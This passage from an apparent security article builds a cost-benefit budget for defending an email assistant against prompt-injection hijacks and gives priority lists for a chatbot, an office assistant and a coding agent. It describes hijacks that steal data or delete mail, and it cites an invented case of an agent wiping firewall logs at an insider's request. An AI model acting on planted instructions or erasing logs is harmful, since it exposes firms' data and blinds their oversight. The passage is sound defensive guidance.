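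The agencies and the vendors also disagree about which jobs to give an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out a mailbox full of contract prices. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 is less restrictive. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that firms should remain able to shut agents down. Greenberg quotes related NCSC guidance that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain it.

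Microsoft assumes that firms already have agents with too much access. It gives them 30 to 90 days to list their agents' identities, remove broad roles, restrict tools and set up full logs, and advises them to finish this before deploying agents more widely.

The six agencies' rule is sensible for critical infrastructure, which is one of their main concerns. For an ordinary office it seems too strict, because a firm can often block the worst outcome and still use the agent. Containment is the better test for Dana's assistant. If her firm can ensure that prices don't leak, it doesn't need to predict everything the assistant might do.

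None of this advice gives a numerical split between the three threats. ETSI comes closest to a method by requiring operators to choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. It also warns that a higher level of risk will remain afterwards. A firm has to use its own numbers to decide how much to spend on each defence.

### A budget for the mail assistant

Suppose Dana's whole sales team now uses the assistant, and attackers target it much more often than in the earlier example. A campaign here means 15 attempts by the same attacker.

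| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns per year | 40 | Assumed |
| Attempts per campaign | 15 | Assumed, to match the Gray Swan benchmark |
| Campaigns that hijack the present model | 20% | Measured on the benchmark for GPT-5.6 Sol, assumed for this firm |
| Campaigns that hijack the better model | 2% | Measured on the benchmark for Opus 5, assumed for this firm |
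| Hijacks that reach valuable data (reach) | 0.5 | Assumed, but the firm can test it |
| Cases where that data gets out (exit) | 0.5 | Assumed, but the firm can test it |
| Hijacks that delete important mail | 0.25 | Assumed |
| Loss per theft | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Loss per deletion | $50,000 | Assumed |

Attackers hijack the assistant eight times a year. That leads to two thefts, costing a combined $400,000, and two deletions, costing a combined $100,000, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year.

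The firm is considering three measures. It could switch to the better model. It could let the assistant write only to known recipients, which lowers exit to 0.05. Or it could cut permissions by removing the right to delete and limiting search to the current email thread, which lowers reach to 0.1.

| Measures in place | Theft | Deletion | Total yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
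| Better model | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Known recipients | $40,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Permission cut | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Better model and known recipients | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Better model and permission cut | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Known recipients and permission cut | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| All three | $800 | $0 | $800 |

The better model saves the most by itself, $450,000. If the firm already has the better model, the recipient rule saves only $36,000 instead of the $360,000 it would save alone, and the permission cut saves $42,000 instead of $420,000. The model's saving also depends on the order of purchase, falling to $72,000 if the permission cut is already in place.

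The combined rows assume that the measures fail independently, which probably makes the losses with several measures look somewhat too low.

### If the benchmark rate is wrong

Suppose real attackers practise on the same product and hijack the better model in 20% of campaigns, as often as the old one. The better model then saves nothing, so a firm that bought only the better model still loses $500,000 a year. Cutting permissions still saves $420,000.

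The permission cut lowers the expected loss from $2.5 million times the hijack rate to $400,000 times the hijack rate. This removes 84% of the loss at any hijack rate, so the cut saves the most money when attackers succeed most often. The better model saves the most only if its benchmark result carries over to real attacks. If attackers hijack it in more than 3.2% of real campaigns, the permission cut alone leaves a smaller loss than the better model alone.

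Even modest doubt about the benchmark can nearly triple the expected savings from the permission cut. Suppose the firm has bought the better model and thinks there's an 80% chance that the 2% rate is right and a 20% chance that the true rate is 20%. Its expected loss is 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $500,000, or $140,000. The permission cut would now save about $118,000, compared with $42,000 when the firm trusted the benchmark completely.

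Permission limits can fail too. If a mistake in the search rule leaves the whole archive open, the limits save only the $100,000 from deletions. But the firm can check the rule by telling the assistant to open an old message and seeing whether the mail server refuses. It can't check the hijack rate as directly, because that depends on attacks nobody has tried yet.

The number of campaigns is also uncertain. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Detections include failed attempts, and Check Point's figure may not represent other firms' mail. If campaigns against Dana's firm rose fivefold, the expected loss would be $2.5 million. Each measure would save five times as much, so their ranking would stay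 the same.

### Adding the cost of lost work

The savings so far don't include the cost of each measure. Suppose the assistant does $200,000 worth of work a year. We should estimate the cost of the two parts of the permission cut separately, because removing the assistant's ability to delete disrupts much less work than limiting its search.

| Measure | Setup and running cost | Lost work | Total yearly cost |
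| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better model | $20,000 | $32,000 | $52,000 |
| Known recipients | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Search limited to the thread | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| No right to delete | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

The estimate of work lost by using the better model is the only one based on a measurement; the others are assumptions. Opus 5 completed 16% fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 on the AgentDyn benchmark, and 16% of $200,000 is $32,000. This is still a rough guess, because the comparison used GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.6 Sol and the benchmark's tasks differ from the assistant's.

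With these costs, the cheapest plan is to keep the present model, allow only known recipients and remove the right to delete. The two controls cost $25,000 and leave an expected loss of $40,000, for a total of $65,000 a year. The $25,000 is 5% of the original loss, far below the Gordon-Loeb ceiling of 37%. Adding the better model would reduce the expected loss by another $36,000 but cost $52,000, while limiting search would reduce it by $32,000 but cost $50,000.

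The best plan depends on the value of the data. The last column of the next table is based on a 20% chance that the better model is no harder to hijack than the old one.

| Loss per theft | Cheapest plan if the benchmark is right | Cheapest plan with a 20% chance that it's wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | Known recipients, no deletion: $29,000 | The same: $29,000 |
| $200,000 | Known recipients, no deletion: $65,000 | The same: $65,000 |
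| $2 million | Those two and the better model: $117,000 | All four measures: about $149,000 |
| $10 million | All four measures: $167,000 | All four measures: $239,000 |

Every plan includes the recipient rule and the ban on deletion because they block little of the system's work and each removes most or all of one kind of loss. The limit on search blocks a lot of work, so it is worthwhile only when the data is very valuable. If each theft costs $2 million, doubt about the benchmark is enough to justify the limit.

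This budget understates the better model's value because it counts only theft and deletion. A hijacked assistant could also give Dana a false summary or send a misleading message to a known customer, and neither cheap control would prevent that. The better model prevents 7.2 hijacks a year. If each hijack causes an average of more than about $2,200 in such harm, the model is worth adding even when a theft costs only $200,000. One badly misjudged order could easily cost more than $2,200. A firm choosing its first model also has no switching cost, so it should probably start with the more resistant one.

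Backups can also change the result. ETSI recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state. If the firm could recover deleted mail for $5,000 instead of losing $50,000, the yearly loss from deletions would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. Banning deletion would then save only $5,000 more than it costs, so a team that relies on the assistant to clear out old mail might reasonably keep the feature.

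### What to do first in three deployments

A public chatbot with no private data needs the fewest limits on access:

1. Check that it really has no private data. Credentials may be sitting in its instructions, customer records in the documents it searches, or other visitors' conversations in its memory.
2. Remove any tools it doesn't need, and use ordinary software to cap the rest, such as the largest discount it can offer.
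3. Stop the chat window from loading images from addresses the model wrote, since visitors may type personal details into the chat.
4. Spend most of the remaining budget on a resistant model and on filters, and test them for false or offensive answers.
5. Limit each visitor's usage, because an attacker can run up the bill without stealing anything.

Guardrails get a larger share here because the answer is the main thing an attacker can corrupt. The firm can accept some failures if a wrong answer does little damage. A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice would need more human checking, even if it had no access to private data.

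An office assistant reads strangers' messages and holds private data, so under the Rule of Two it shouldn't also act freely:

1. Restrict recipients, close the image and link routes, and remove permanent deletion. In the worked budget, the recipient rule and the ban on deletion cut the expected loss from $500,000 to $40,000.
2. Give the assistant its own identity and list everything it can reach, including accounts that it could recover by email.
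3. Choose a resistant model and test the whole assistant on a copy of a mailbox.
4. Limit archive search if the mailbox holds data worth millions, or if the team rarely needs old mail. Otherwise, allow a search only when the user asks for it.
5. Set up logs and decoys, and practise shutting the assistant down.
6. Buy a separate injection detector only if tests show that it still prevents enough harm to pay for itself.

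The firm should log blocked and failed tool calls from the first day, even if the full monitoring system comes later. Those records would help replace the assumed number of campaigns with a measured one.

A coding agent with production access can change the systems that customers use. It usually also reads bug reports, web pages and outside software packages, so it breaks the Rule of Two from the start:

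1. Take production access away from any session that reads outside text. The agent can propose a change, and a separate process can release it after a person has reviewed it.
2. Replace its credentials with short-lived ones for test systems, and make sure it can't write to caches or files that the release process uses. The attack on Cline went through a shared cache.
3. Run it in a sandbox that the firm discards after each task, with a strict list of network destinations. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.
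4. Keep backups and logs where the agent can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented agent that a malicious insider asks to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both because its permissions allow it.
5. Add a resistant model and a classifier that checks each action, which should also catch some of the agent's own mistakes.

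The firm should take the first step before piloting the agent on live systems, because one mistake there could outweigh all the work the agent saves. If an emergency requires direct access, a named person can approve the exact command and grant access for a few minutes. The firm should then cancel the credential and check that it no longer works.
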